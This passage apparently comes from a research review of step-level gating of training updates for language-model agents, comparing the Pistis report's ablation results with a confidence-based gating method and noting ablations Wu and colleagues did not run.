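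Gains of about a point are in line with results for similar gates on single agents. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method that blocks positive updates for steps judged ineffective. Removing the block lowered the average score by 0.4 points across 18 benchmarks and by 1.2 points on search tasks. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) had already gated updates in both directions for reasoning steps, using the model's own confidence instead of a grader. This saves the work of grading but could protect mistakes the model is confident about.

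Wu and colleagues did not train a version that used the labels directly as rewards, or one whose grader was not given the reference answer. Either could show whether the improvement comes from the gate itself or from giving the grader that answer.
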